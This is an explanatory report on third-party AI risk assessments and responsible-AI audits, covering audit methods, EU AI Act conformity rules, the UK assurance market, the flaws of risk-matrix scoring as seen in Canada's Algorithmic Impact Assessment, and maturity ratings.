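# Third-party AI risk assessments and responsible-AI audits

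## What is a third-party AI assessment, and who sells one?

In a third-party AI assessment, an outside organisation evaluates an AI system or the organisation that builds or uses it. Most of the systems are ordinary commercial software that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers, flags suspicious insurance claims or answers customers' questions. The company that pays may be the vendor, which sells the system, or the deployer, which uses it on people. The buyer may receive a risk score, a rating of how mature its AI practices are, a pass mark or a certificate.

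AI auditing is less established than financial auditing, which has two centuries of precedent on independence and shared standards for what counts as evidence. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, found no consensus on how to perform an AI audit and little guidance in the laws that call for one, so auditors work out their own methods. All of them work for BABL AI, a firm in Iowa City that sells such audits, and they disclose that wider use of audits is in their business interest. Their account is still one of the more useful ones because they have performed audits themselves and describe the process step by step.

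### The vocabulary

In the strict sense, an audit compares something with stated criteria and ends in a finding on whether it meets them. Lam and colleagues insist on a finding because regulators, customers and the people a tool affects must be able to act on the audit, and an open-ended discussion gives them little basis for doing so.

Unlike an audit, a risk assessment or impact assessment need not give a yes or no against each criterion. A risk assessment asks what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be. An impact assessment starts with the people affected by the system and asks how it may affect them. Lam and colleagues treat the two together, as work that companies mostly do in-house and that produces something like a ranked list of harms, with reasons. A bank that orders an impact assessment of its loan-scoring model therefore gets an analysis of possible harms to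 consider.

"Assurance" is more confusing, because British officials use the word more broadly than accountants do. Accountants, and Lam and colleagues, use it for work by an outside professional that gives readers justified confidence in a claim, often one the client has made about itself. *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, a notice from BCS, the UK's chartered institute for IT, uses it for all measuring, evaluating and communicating of whether AI systems are trustworthy and work as intended. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) treats auditing as one specialism within that larger field and includes developers and deployers among those who can carry out assurance. A developer that tests its own model is therefore doing assurance in the British officials' sense but not in the accountants'. Anyone who sees "assured" on a vendor's website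 should check which sense the vendor means.

Certification is a formal statement that an organisation or a system meets a named standard, usually for a set period. Accreditation is an official body's confirmation that the certifier is competent and impartial. In Britain that body is UKAS, the national accreditation service. Usage varies here too. The audit that Lam and colleagues describe ends with a "certification" that can record a fail, which most buyers would not expect.

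People use even the word "audit" loosely. They apply it to journalists' investigations of a company's pricing algorithm, a developer's own checks before release, and assessments by outside teams that work closely with the client. Lam and colleagues exclude the journalists' work because journalists have no formal access to the system. They also count an outside contractor's work as self-assessment if the contractor lacks strong safeguards against conflicts of interest. By that definition, some of what firms sell as third-party work would not qualify.

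### What the assessor examines

An assessor can examine the organisation or the AI system. Assessing the organisation means reading its policies, finding out who approves new tools and checking whether the risk committee meets. Assessing the system means examining its data, outputs and errors. Certification against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, assesses the organisation, since it covers a company's management system. A bias test on a hiring tool assesses the system. A good result on one doesn't imply a good result on the other, because a well-run company can ship a biased tool, and a tool that passes its tests today may come from a company where nobody is assigned to make sure it keeps passing.

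Assessments also differ in who does the testing. In direct assessment, the auditor runs the tests, with access to the model or to the people it affects. In indirect verification, the client runs the tests and submits the results with supporting policies and records, and the auditor judges whether that evidence is good enough. Lam and colleagues concede that direct assessment may protect better against rubber-stamping. They still base their method on indirect verification because it is cheaper when a client has dozens or hundreds of algorithms and its own audit team, and because auditors don't have to judge the rigour of tests they designed themselves.

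Separating the tester from the judge stops auditors from assessing their own work, but this second reason is weaker than it looks because the client still chooses the tests and the data. An auditor working from a submitted file is well placed to notice a bad test, but will find it much harder to notice that a test is missing.

Both methods are limited by what the assessor can access. According to the UK government, an assessor may need information on the system's intended boundaries of use, its inputs and outputs, its algorithm and parameters, the arrangements for monitoring and updating it, and the governance paperwork. Depending on the service, access can range from the model's inner workings to documents alone. Clients often withhold information, some because they worry about trade secrets or security, and others because they have never kept the records in a form they could hand over.

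### One engagement from start to finish

Lam and colleagues define their method, the criterion audit, as an independent outside evaluation that determines whether a system meets the requirements of a "normative framework", meaning a law or a published standard. The criteria have to be public, and specific enough for an auditor to reach an unambiguous opinion from obtainable evidence. Auditors need standardised training and accreditation, which hardly exist yet, and at least part of the result has to be public.

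The paper's worked example is a tool that employers use to screen applicants, which New York City's bias-audit law covers. BABL AI has sold audits under that law since 2022. The audit described in the paper has fourteen criteria. Eight concern disparate impact, meaning whether the tool's results differ between groups such as men and women. Three concern governance and require that someone at the company be accountable for that risk, with defined duties and evidence of having carried them out. The last three require the company to have done a risk assessment that identifies and properly evaluates risks of bias. The law explicitly requires only the disparate-impact analysis. BABL AI added the governance and risk-assessment criteria, reasoning that an auditor cannot vouch for a calculation without knowing who was responsible for it and what they were looking for.

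The auditor first scopes the engagement, using a questionnaire or interviews to learn what the tool does, how people use it and whether anyone has tested it for bias.

Then the client submits documents for each criterion. For governance, this might be an AI risk committee's charter. For disparate impact, it includes a description of the dataset and a justification for what the client counted as a good outcome. A hiring tool may look even-handed if the client counts interviews, but much less so if it counts job offers. The auditor reads the documents, asks for more where the evidence is weak, may interview staff or outsiders, and forms a preliminary opinion.

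In the next step, verification, the auditor checks that the evidence is true, for example by reading official communication logs or watching the client redo a bias calculation during an interview. This is the closest the auditor gets to testing in an indirect audit, whereas a direct assessor would run tests on the model itself.

Lam and colleagues give an example of how the parts of the file should inform each other. Suppose the client's risk assessment notes that recruiters mostly contact candidates on the first page of results. The auditor who reads this should tell the colleague checking the disparate-impact figures, who would otherwise have no reason to ask whether the client's metric accounts for page position. If it doesn't, the figures may be correct but fail to reflect how the tool affects which candidates recruiters contact.

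After verification, the auditor forms a final opinion and writes the report. The report should state the scope, describe the algorithm, summarize the work done and include a statement on independence. It should also show whether the system met each criterion, the overall outcome and the auditor's formal opinion. The client may read the report before publication, but only to correct factual errors or material omissions. The engagement ends with certification, which is either a pass or a fail.

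Two parts of this model, publication and a shared meaning for the result, are far from standard practice. Most auditors release neither their results nor their procedures, often because they have signed confidentiality agreements. Financial auditors choose among four defined types of opinion, including a "disclaimer", in which they decline to give one and must explain why, but AI auditing has no widely adopted equivalent. The one exception Lam and colleagues found in law is the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms and requires auditors to conclude "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Elsewhere, two firms may set quite different requirements for a pass.

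Lam and colleagues acknowledge that publishing the criteria also lets a company study them and tailor its file to fit, but they did not expect this to be an immediate concern.

### The sellers

The best-known entrants are the Big Four accountancy firms: Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. Kissin (2025) reported in the Financial Times article *Big Four firms race to develop audits for AI products* that Deloitte, EY and PwC were preparing to launch AI assurance services. The firms hoped to repeat the profits they had made from checking companies' environmental, social and governance figures. Richard Tedder, an audit partner at Deloitte, called AI assurance "critical" to the adoption of AI. City AM also quoted the remark in *Big Four giants eye AI assurance tools*. He may be right, but his firm stands to profit from selling the service. These firms have the trust of boards and long experience of checking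 other people's paperwork, but neither amounts to skill in testing a model.

Certification bodies have a background in product and management standards. One of them, the British Standards Institution (BSI), also tests AI systems. Its Algorithm Auditing and Dataset Testing service examines a system's algorithms, models and datasets to verify independently that the system performs as intended. According to the UK government, BSI uses a technical standard, ISO/IEC 24027, to keep its bias measurements consistent across clients.

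Specialist auditors such as BABL AI work almost entirely on AI, and tend to employ both data scientists and people trained in ethics or law. Strategy consultancies review a client's governance and advise on what to change. Software platforms sell tools for the routine parts of an assessment: an inventory of a company's AI systems, questionnaires for the staff who run them, automated tests, and a dashboard that gathers the results. A platform alone provides only a weak form of third-party assessment, because the client's own employees usually enter the information.

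The types overlap in practice. Lam and colleagues, for example, describe themselves as both auditors and consultants. The types are also mostly funded the same way. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) note in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* that in most third-party algorithm audits today, the organisation under audit pays the auditor.

### Why clients buy

Reputation is the simplest reason a company with a competent internal team might still pay an outsider to assess its AI. The UK government notes that, for the public, who does the checking matters as much as how they do it. Similarly, a business that will have to answer for a hiring tool's decisions has good reason to ask the vendor for outside evidence before signing a contract.

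Insurance is a newer, plausible source of demand for outside assessments. Scottish Financial News' *Demand for AI trust fuels new audit frontier* mentions that some insurers have started to offer policies against losses from malfunctioning AI tools, such as customer-service chatbots. An insurer has to estimate how often a tool will fail, and an outside assessment can inform that estimate. This does not show that insurers already require one.

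Sellers most readily cite the law as a reason to buy an assessment, but in Europe this reason is easy to overestimate because the main legal duties have been postponed. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Vendors of these systems, whom the Act calls providers, must among other things run a risk management system, keep logs, govern their data and arrange for human oversight. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards and national authorities were late. Lawmakers moved the dates in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices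 and lifts. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* has the same dates.

Before selling a high-risk system, a vendor must put it through a "conformity assessment", a check against the Act's requirements. That sounds like work for an outside assessor, and mostly it is not. The European Commission's *Article 43* page sets out when a vendor needs a notified body, which is an assessor that a national authority has officially designated. For products, the Omnibus has since replaced the original wording. Together they come to this:

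| Type of high-risk system | Does it need an outside assessor? | Duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, where the vendor has fully applied the EU's harmonised standards or common specifications | Vendor's choice | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems, where those standards are missing or the vendor has not fully applied them | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Other Annex III uses, including hiring, education and credit scoring | No; the vendor checks itself | 2 December 2027 |
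| AI in products under EU safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts | Only if the product's own safety law requires one | 2 August 2028 |

The third row covers most of the systems that commercial auditors talk about. A vendor of hiring software can meet the Act's conformity rule without an outside review, so hiring an auditor is voluntary, perhaps a way for the vendor to organize its own documentation. The Commission can later extend the notified-body procedure to these uses, after considering how well self-checking works and whether there are enough notified bodies to handle the work.

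If the late standards still do not exist when the duties begin, and the Commission has issued no common specifications in their place, every vendor of a high-risk biometric system will need an outside assessor. Once the standards arrive, a vendor that follows them in full can assess its own system instead.

For products, the Omnibus clarifies that adding a high-risk AI component does not by itself require a manufacturer to use an outside assessor. If the product's own law lets the manufacturer rely on harmonised standards instead, it can still do so, provided it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all of the AI Act's requirements for the system. A vendor that lawfully put a type of system on the market before the cut-off date may keep selling that type without new certification as long as the design stays the same.

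### The British market and its quality problem

Britain, by contrast, is trying to build up its assessors without a general law that requires anyone to use them. The UK government valued its AI assurance market at £1.01 billion in gross value added in 2024, with about 12,500 people employed. It projected £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption are removed. These figures cover assurance in the broad British sense, and according to the government's roadmap, third-party firms are a relatively small part of the market. The number of companies is also unclear. The minister's foreword gives a total of more than 524 in the market, while the introduction gives an estimate of 161 UK-based assurance firms, and the roadmap doesn't explain the difference.

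The government wants the sector to grow, but it called the quality of the goods and services on sale "currently unclear". Certificates of competence in AI assurance existed, but no UKAS-accredited organisation issued them. The government also cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could result in harm.

Skills were another barrier. An assessor may need to know machine learning, law, governance and the client's industry, and nobody had settled which combination the job requires. Research with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, found that firms mostly train auditors in-house because outside courses are expensive and of little practical use. The two remaining barriers were clients' reluctance to share information and the lack of places where assessors and developers could work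 on new methods together. The government promised an £11 million innovation fund to address the second.

To raise quality, the British government considered certifying individual assessors, certifying the processes they use, or accrediting whole firms. It chose to start with individuals. It reasoned that certifying a process such as a bias audit might suggest a consensus on method that does not exist, and would make methods slower to change as practice improved. There were also too few standards to accredit firms against, although UKAS was already piloting accreditation for bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001. The reasoning is sound, but buyers could still hire a qualified assessor who applies a poor method, and the plan leaves the choice of method open for now.

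Progress since then has been slow. In June 2026, nine months after the roadmap, the government announced a consortium chaired by BCS. techUK, the trade association that leads the consortium's industry group, says in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) that the first-year mandate includes a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework. The consortium is also mapping what information assessors need from clients. According to techUK's *One year on*, all three were still in progress a year after the roadmap. A professional certificate or register for AI assessors would depend on that work being finished first.

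## How do questionnaire answers become a risk score?

Many third-party assessments convert questionnaire answers into a number or a colour. Firms seldom publish their scoring rules, just as most AI auditors don't publish their procedures. Some governments and research institutes do publish their scoring rules, so this section uses public instruments in place of commercial ones. A firm's points and weights will differ from those in public instruments, but the steps are probably similar.

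### From one answer to a coloured band

Suppose a scheme scores the risk that a tool for ranking job applicants ranks women too low. The vendor fills in a questionnaire, and one question is when it last tested the tool's results by sex. The options are "in the last six months" (1 point), "in the last two years" (3 points) and "never" (5 points). The vendor ticks "never", so the answer scores 5 points.

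The assessor then combines several answers into a likelihood from 1 to 5. Suppose only two questions count. The testing question has a weight of 2, and the vendor's answer scores 5 points. The question about how much the tool learned from past hiring decisions has a weight of 1, and the vendor's answer scores 2 points. The likelihood is the weighted average, (2 × 5 + 1 × 2) ÷ 3 = 4. After an interview, the assessor rates the impact as 4 too. Multiplying likelihood by impact gives an inherent risk, the risk before accounting for controls, of 16 out of 25.

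The deduction for controls comes next. The vendor has a written policy that a recruiter must review every rejection, and under this scheme such a policy reduces the score by 50%, leaving a residual risk of 8. If scores up to 6 are green, 7 to 14 amber and 15 or more red, the tool has moved from red to amber.

If the vendor had ticked "in the last two years", the likelihood would have been 2.67, which rounds to 3. The inherent risk would then be 12 and the residual risk 6, which is green. That one answer would change the rating from amber to green, although it shows only when the vendor ran a test, not what the test found. The scheme's designer chose the points, the weights, the 50% figure and the colour boundaries, and could have defended quite different choices.

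The UK government's guidance for public bodies uses the same multiplication. In the *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), published in September, project teams score the likelihood and impact of each risk from 1 to 5 and multiply them. The bands for likelihood and for financial loss are:

| Score | Likelihood | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 5% | Below £10,000 |
| 2 | 5–20% | £10,000–£50,000 |
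| 3 | 20–50% | £50,000–£200,000 |
| 4 | 50–80% | £200,000–£1 million |
| 5 | Above 80% | Above £1 million |

Downtime, complaints and staff turnover have similar numerical bands. Fairness is rated in words instead, from "no change" through "slight", "noticeable" and "significant" to "severe" negative impact. Two teams could easily choose different words for the same impact.

A risk often has more than one kind of impact. The guidance lets the team use either the highest impact score or a weighted combination. Suppose a likely failure (4) would cost little money (2) but be severely unfair to some applicants (5). The risk score is 4 × 5 = 20 if the team uses the highest impact, or 4 × 3.5 = 14 if it weights the two impacts equally.

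### Canada's points system

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment calculates a risk score by adding up points for the answers. It is a self-assessment that federal departments, not outside assessors, must complete for their own automated decision systems. It is a useful example because both the scoring rules and completed forms are public. The current rules, dated May 2026, are in the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the central agency that maintains the questionnaire.

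Answers to the risk questions add points to a raw impact score, and answers about safeguards add points to a mitigation score. There is no separate score for likelihood.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total raw impact score | 65 | 169 |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
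| De-risking and mitigation measures | 37 | 67 |
| Total mitigation score | 41 | 77 |

These maximums reflect a judgement about how much each topic matters. Questions about data can add slightly more to the total than questions about impact, which cover effects on people's rights, health and income, and whether a decision can be reversed.

A department that earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points deducts 15% from its raw score; otherwise it deducts nothing. The result is the "current score", which determines the impact level as a percentage of the 169 available points. Level I (little or no impact) covers 0–25%, Level II (moderate) 26–50%, Level III (high) 51–75% and Level IV (very high) 76–100%.

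Suppose a system has a raw score of 90. This is how one mitigation point can change the outcome:

| | 61 mitigation points | 62 mitigation points |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the 77 available | 79.2% | 80.5% |
| Deduction | None | 15% of 90 = 13.5 |
| Current score | 90 | 76.5 |
| Share of 169 | 53.3% | 45.3% |
| Impact level | III | II |

The department's level drops only once it has 62 points. The level determines what the department must do next, and higher levels have stricter requirements for peer review and human involvement in decisions.

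The 80% cutoff is crude, but other parts of the design are careful. The deduction can never lower a system by more than one level, and it can't bring a system with a raw score above 60% of the maximum down to Level II. In the made-up scheme, by contrast, one policy halved the risk. A department also can't lower its level by carrying out the measures that the level requires. It would have to complete a new assessment with updated information about the project.

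PSPC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, a published form from Canada's federal procurement department, shows how the deduction works. It covers an AI assistant for staff working through a backlog of pay cases. The department used an earlier questionnaire, for which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* then listed a maximum of 126 raw points and 46 mitigation points. The assistant had a raw score of 54 and a mitigation score of 37. The mitigation score was just above the 36.8 needed for the deduction, so the raw score was reduced by 15% to 45.9, rounded to 46. The system was at Level II with or without the deduction.

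One answer on that form also shows how loosely points can be tied to risk, because it raised the score for a benefit. PSPC rated the effect on people's health and well-being as "moderate", which added 2 points instead of 1, and explained that the assistant would make its employees' work less repetitive and less stressful.

### Why multiplying ranks misleads

Canada's method avoids a problem that affects any scheme that multiplies likelihood by impact. Scores from 1 to 5 are ordinal, meaning that they rank things without measuring the distance between them. Multiplying the scores treats an impact of 4 as exactly twice as bad as an impact of 2, although the scale only shows that it is worse.

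When a score is likelihood multiplied by impact, the ranking of risks can depend on how the bands are numbered. A risk with likelihood 2 and impact 5 scores 10, and a risk with likelihood 3 and impact 4 scores 12. If the five impact bands are numbered 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 instead of 1 to 5, the scores become 32 and 24. The ranking reverses even though the bands are in the same order and neither risk has changed.

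The width of the bands causes another problem. Suppose likelihood band 3 is 10–40% and band 4 is 40–70%, while impact band 3 is €0.1m–1m and band 4 is €1m–10m. The table compares three risks by score and by expected loss (probability multiplied by amount).

| Risk | Likelihood | Loss | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 39% (band 3) | €9m (band 4) | 12 | €3.51m |
| B | 41% (band 4) | €0.11m (band 3) | 12 | About €0.045m |
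| C | 41% (band 4) | €1.1m (band 4) | 16 | About €0.45m |

Risks A and B have the same score, although A's expected loss is nearly 78 times as large. Risk C ranks above A, which is a worse error because C's expected loss is about an eighth of A's. In this matrix, a score of 12 can correspond to an expected loss anywhere from €0.04m to €4m.

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) examined the mathematics of risk matrices, the grids that turn a likelihood band and a severity band into a priority. He found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, for example less than 10%. They can also give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, which he called "range compression". He found little rigorous research on whether matrices improve decisions.

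Cox's harshest finding is that a matrix can be "worse than useless" when the likelier risks are the milder ones, because it leads to worse decisions than choosing at random. Suppose likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, and each is split at 0.5 into low and high. A risk at 0.4 on both scales is low on both and gets the bottom rating, with a product of 0.16. A risk with a likelihood of 0.7 and a severity of 0.1 is high on one scale, so it gets a middle rating, but its product is only 0.07. The same is true if those two values are swapped. The matrix therefore ranks the largest of the three risks last, while a coin toss between it and either of the others would be right half the time.

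Such sets of risks are "quite common", according to Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's paper. AI products seem likely to produce them. For example, a customer-service chatbot may often get a shop's opening hours wrong and very occasionally give someone dangerous medical advice.

The UK bands have the same weaknesses, and the top band has no upper limit. Under the *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, a 19% chance of losing £50 million scores 2 × 5 = 10, with an expected loss of £9.5 million. An 81% chance of losing £51,000 scores higher, at 5 × 3 = 15, although the expected loss is only about £41,000.

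Julian Talbot (2018), a risk management practitioner who defends matrices, accepts that they can produce misleading ratings when the people using them are inexperienced, biased or have an agenda. But he objects that the consequence table in Cox's article is a poor example of how to define severity. Better definitions help, particularly when they replace a word such as "noticeable", but they don't fix the arithmetic. The euro bands above are precise, and the scores based on them are still misleading.

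### Controls that exist only on paper

In the made-up hiring example, a written policy cut the risk score from 16 to 8. If the recruiters are too busy to follow the policy, women whom the tool wrongly ranks low will miss out at the same rate as before, and the residual risk will still be 16. An assessor who reads the policy but not the review logs will report 8.

This mistake is easy to make because so many AI controls begin as documents. Many of the treatments suggested in the *AI Risk Management Toolkit* begin with "Establish policies". For hallucinations, the false statements that AI models make up, its only suggestion is to establish policies and procedures for end users to check the output. The toolkit classes this as "transference", which means shifting the risk to someone else. For poor accuracy, it also suggests telling end users that they rely on the outputs at their own risk. That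 may reduce the department's liability, but it doesn't make wrong answers less likely.

The same list also includes adversarial testing by outside experts and alerts when a live system performs differently than it did in tests. An assessor could reasonably give a lot of credit for those. But the guidance has no formula for how much any treatment should lower a score, so the team has to decide how much credit a policy deserves.

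In Canada, a department can initially earn points for controls that don't exist yet. GCcollab's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), on a Canadian government wiki, lists two versions of many mitigation questions. During design, for example, a department answers whether it *will* have a documented process for testing its data for bias, so a plan is enough for a "yes"; during implementation, it answers whether it has one. PSPC's pay assistant was still in its design phase and working on synthetic data when it earned its 37 mitigation points.

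The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat partly addresses this by requiring departments to repeat the assessment before the system goes into production and to publish the second version, which must report what they have done rather than what they plan to do. Even so, a department may have a "documented process" that nobody uses. Departments need only be ready to provide documentary evidence, where applicable, if asked.

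*Responsible AI Question Bank* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2024) presents a set of assessment questions built by researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. They reviewed 16 AI risk frameworks, drew their questions from five of them, including Canada's, and tried an early version in interviews with eight AI project teams. Because most of the questions call for a yes or a no, the researchers warned of a "checkbox mentality", in which a very poor document or process counts simply because it exists. Their remedy was to ask for evidence and judge its quality, although measuring quality was not the main focus of their study.

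The question bank also links questions for executives and senior managers to more detailed ones for developers. Together, the detailed answers give what Lee and colleagues call a "crude metric" for the broader question. For example, four answers from developers can inform an executive's answer about whether the company manages bias. This is better than asking the executive alone, but if three of the four are about whether a document exists, the company can look good on bias without anyone having measured it. The same problem arises when assessors average whole domains into a maturity rating.

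### The client's own answers

A good scoring method is of little use if the answers are wrong, and the person answering usually has an interest in the result. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* show how much the result can depend on one debatable answer.

The department wanted to use a machine-learning model to sort recalculations of Employment Insurance claims, which had numbered about 300,000 a year since 2013. The model predicts whether a recalculation would raise someone's benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. Staff could then close the "no change" files, apart from random spot checks, and concentrate on the rest.

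The raw score was 30 out of 126, or 23.8%, which is Level I. Of those 30 points, 18 came from questions about data and 9 from questions about impact. Connecting to other IT systems added 4 points. The effect on people's economic interests added 1, the minimum, because the department rated it "little to no impact". The department explained that the model identifies claims with no change at a rate of 90%. It acknowledged that, in the worst case, the model would mark someone owed a higher benefit as "no change", but did not estimate how many people this would affect.

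One question was whether the clients in this line of business are particularly vulnerable. The department answered no, which scored 0 points. On the same version of the questionnaire, PSPC had answered yes for public servants with pay problems and the staff handling their cases, which added 3 points. Three more points would have raised the insurance model's score to 33, or 26.2%, and put it in Level II.

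At Level II, the department would have had to publish an expert's review of the system or describe the system in a peer-reviewed journal. It would also have had to analyse the system's effects on different groups and give clients a plain-language notice. Level I requires none of these. It is debatable whether people claiming unemployment benefits are "particularly vulnerable", but the description fits them at least as well as it fits civil servants with payroll errors.

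Two other answers on the form seem to conflict. The department said under risks that the model would interface with other IT systems, but it received a mitigation point for using the information in a closed system with no connection to any other system. The answers may refer to different parts of the set-up, and an outside assessor would want to ask whether they do.

A June 2025 update to the questionnaire added more detailed questions about systems, algorithms and impacts, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. In the revised text on GCcollab, the department must say whether it serves equity-denied groups, name them and describe how it will prevent harm to them. These requirements replace the question about "particularly vulnerable" clients and make it harder to dismiss the matter with a bare "no".

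Revisions also make old and new scores hard to compare. Another published form, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for what appears to be the same insurance project, has a score of 27 but puts the system at Level II. With a maximum of 126 points, 27 would be Level I. The most likely explanation is that the form used a different version of the questionnaire, with a lower maximum. A buyer comparing two vendors' commercial scores could have the same problem and not learn which version each firm had used.

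The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments that don't know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score. This is prudent for questions about mitigation, since a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But it is a poor rule for questions about risk, because not knowing about a danger adds as little to the score as ruling it out. A cautious scheme would give unknown risks the highest score until someone had checked.

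Departments can also see the effect of each answer before committing to it. An earlier online version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* kept answers on the user's own computer and let users run the questionnaire as often as they liked. This helps with planning, but it also lets a team find out which answer it would have to change to get a lower level.

Publication makes up for some of this in Canada. Anyone can read the insurance form, disagree with an answer and work out how a different answer would have changed the score. Commercial assessments are mostly confidential, so the assessor has to check the answers instead. An outside assessor has an advantage over a department assessing its own work, but only if the contract gives it the time and access to check.

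### When a score is still useful

Defenders of scores usually say they are quick and get people talking. A bank with 300 AI tools can't examine them all in depth this year, but it can use a short questionnaire to decide where to start. Scoring can also reveal disagreements, such as when the engineers rate the likelihood of a failure as 2 and the complaints team rates it as 4. The bank benefits from knowing about that disagreement, whatever the final score is.

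The designers of public tools make fairly modest claims about them. The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* is meant as "a starting point", and much of it consists of questions for teams to discuss. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* notes that the team in charge of Canada's questionnaire calls it a work in progress.

The defence holds when the score only decides the order in which people review systems and the gaps between scores are large. A tool that scores 20 out of 25 probably deserves attention before one that scores 4. But a tool that scores 12 may well deserve attention before one that scores 16, as the euro example shows. The bank should also examine a random sample of its low scorers, because nobody would otherwise recheck a system wrongly marked green. Some answers should trigger a full review whatever the total, such as an answer that the tool helps decide who receives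 a benefit.

A company that lets the score make the decision, by approving every tool below 10 or picking the vendor with the lower number, is relying on differences that the method can't measure. Cox concluded that organisations also can't allocate resources effectively using a matrix's categories. A risk's colour doesn't show how much a fix would cost or how much of the risk the fix would remove.

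*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing ranks altogether with probabilities and ranges of value. Anyone who puts a risk in a numerical band has already made a rough estimate, even though, as the UK guidance warns, there is little historical data for a new AI system. In the euro example, likelihood band 3 and impact band 4 mean a 10–40% chance of losing €1m–10m, or an expected loss of €0.1m–4m. That range is wide, but a buyer is better off seeing it than a score of "12". Some harms, such as a violation of someone's rights, have no sensible price. The assessor should describe these in words and leave them out of the multiplication.

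## How does an organisation get a maturity rating?

A maturity rating places an organisation on an ordered scale, such as "basic" to "advanced", according to how developed its AI practices are. It usually covers the whole organisation, including who is responsible for AI risk, what training staff get and how teams test their tools, whereas a risk score usually concerns one system. Managers have used such scales since the 1980s, including for software development. Consultancies now sell them for "responsible AI", the industry's term for developing and using AI safely, fairly and lawfully.

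### The parts of a maturity scale

A maturity scale divides an organisation's AI practices into topics, usually called dimensions or domains, and describes each level for each topic. The assessor collects evidence, picks the level that matches it for each topic, and uses a rule to combine the levels into one rating.

The GSMA, the trade association for mobile operators, publishes a scale with all of these parts, which draws on insights from the consultancy McKinsey (GSMA, 2024). It has five dimensions (vision, operating model, technical controls, third parties, and change management and communications), which split into 20 topics. The levels are Foundational, Evolving, Performing and Advanced. An operator is Foundational on technical controls if they are ad hoc and manual. It is Performing if it has technical guardrails, documented incident response plans and the beginnings of risk monitoring.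 To be Advanced, it must monitor risks automatically and update the plans regularly.

Most of the suggested evidence is paperwork, such as published principles, job descriptions and a register of AI uses, which can be an Excel file. The list also includes logs and monitoring dashboards. GSMA kept the list short to limit the burden on operators, though an assessor can ask for more. GSMA also suggests tracking figures such as the share of staff who have completed training, but these don't directly affect the rating.

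Under the instructions for GSMA's *RAI Maturity Assessment Tool*, a company can select a level for a topic only if it meets every criterion for that level and for all the levels below it. If it is unsure between two levels, it must choose the lower one. Some topics have no criteria for Foundational, the lowest level, so a company that has done nothing on one of these still counts as Foundational.

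The overall rating is much less strict than the topic levels because it is their mean. Suppose an operator is Advanced (4) on the 16 topics outside technical controls and Foundational (1) on the four within it. The mean is (16 × 4 + 4 × 1) ÷ 20 = 3.4, which is above Performing (3). This operator would have trained its staff, published its principles and put AI clauses in its contracts, but its technical controls would be ad hoc and manual.

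The level a company should aim for depends on its plans for AI. An operator that mostly uses off-the-shelf tools internally can aim lower than one whose AI makes decisions about customers on its own. GSMA lets operators use their own staff or an outside firm to do the rating, and the online tool is a self-assessment. A rating that a company gives itself is not independently verified, even if another organisation wrote the questions. BT's chief data and AI officer nonetheless called the framework an "independent way to verify" BT's approach, in a comment on GSMA's *Navigating the Path of Responsible AI*.

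### Other scales and their rules

*Evolving AI Risk Management* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2024) presents a questionnaire for grading how well a company follows the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute. The framework is voluntary and does not include a grading method. It groups its advice under four headings: Map (learn what the risks are), Measure (find out how large they are), Manage (reduce them) and Govern (organise this work across the company).

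It has 60 statements in nine topics, such as "We regularly evaluate and document bias and fairness issues related to this AI system". An evaluator can score every statement or only the nine topics, and skips anything that a system is too early in its development to need. For each one, the evaluator judges three things as low, medium or high. "Coverage" is how many of NIST's recommended activities the company carries out. "Robustness" is whether it does them regularly and systematically, with trained people and enough money. "Input diversity" is how widely it consults people inside and outside the company. Low counts as one point, medium as two and high as three, and the total determines the score:

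| Total points | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Low, low, low | 1 |
| 4–5 | Medium, medium, low | 2 |
| 6–7 | High, medium, low | 3 |
| 8 | High, high, medium | 4 |
| 9 | High, high, high | 5 |

As an example, Dotan and colleagues scored how OpenAI and Duolingo, the language-learning company, measure risk, using one public 2023 document from each. OpenAI's 1,200-word statement on safety covered performance and privacy but left out fairness and intellectual property. It rated low on all three counts and got a 1. Duolingo's 18-page standards for its English test rated high for covering most of NIST's risk areas, medium for describing the work in some detail without showing that staff did it, and low because they gave no sign that the company consulted test takers or universities. Those ratings add up to six points, which gives a score of 3. The scores are based only on the documents,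 so OpenAI may have measured more than it described, and Duolingo may have done less.

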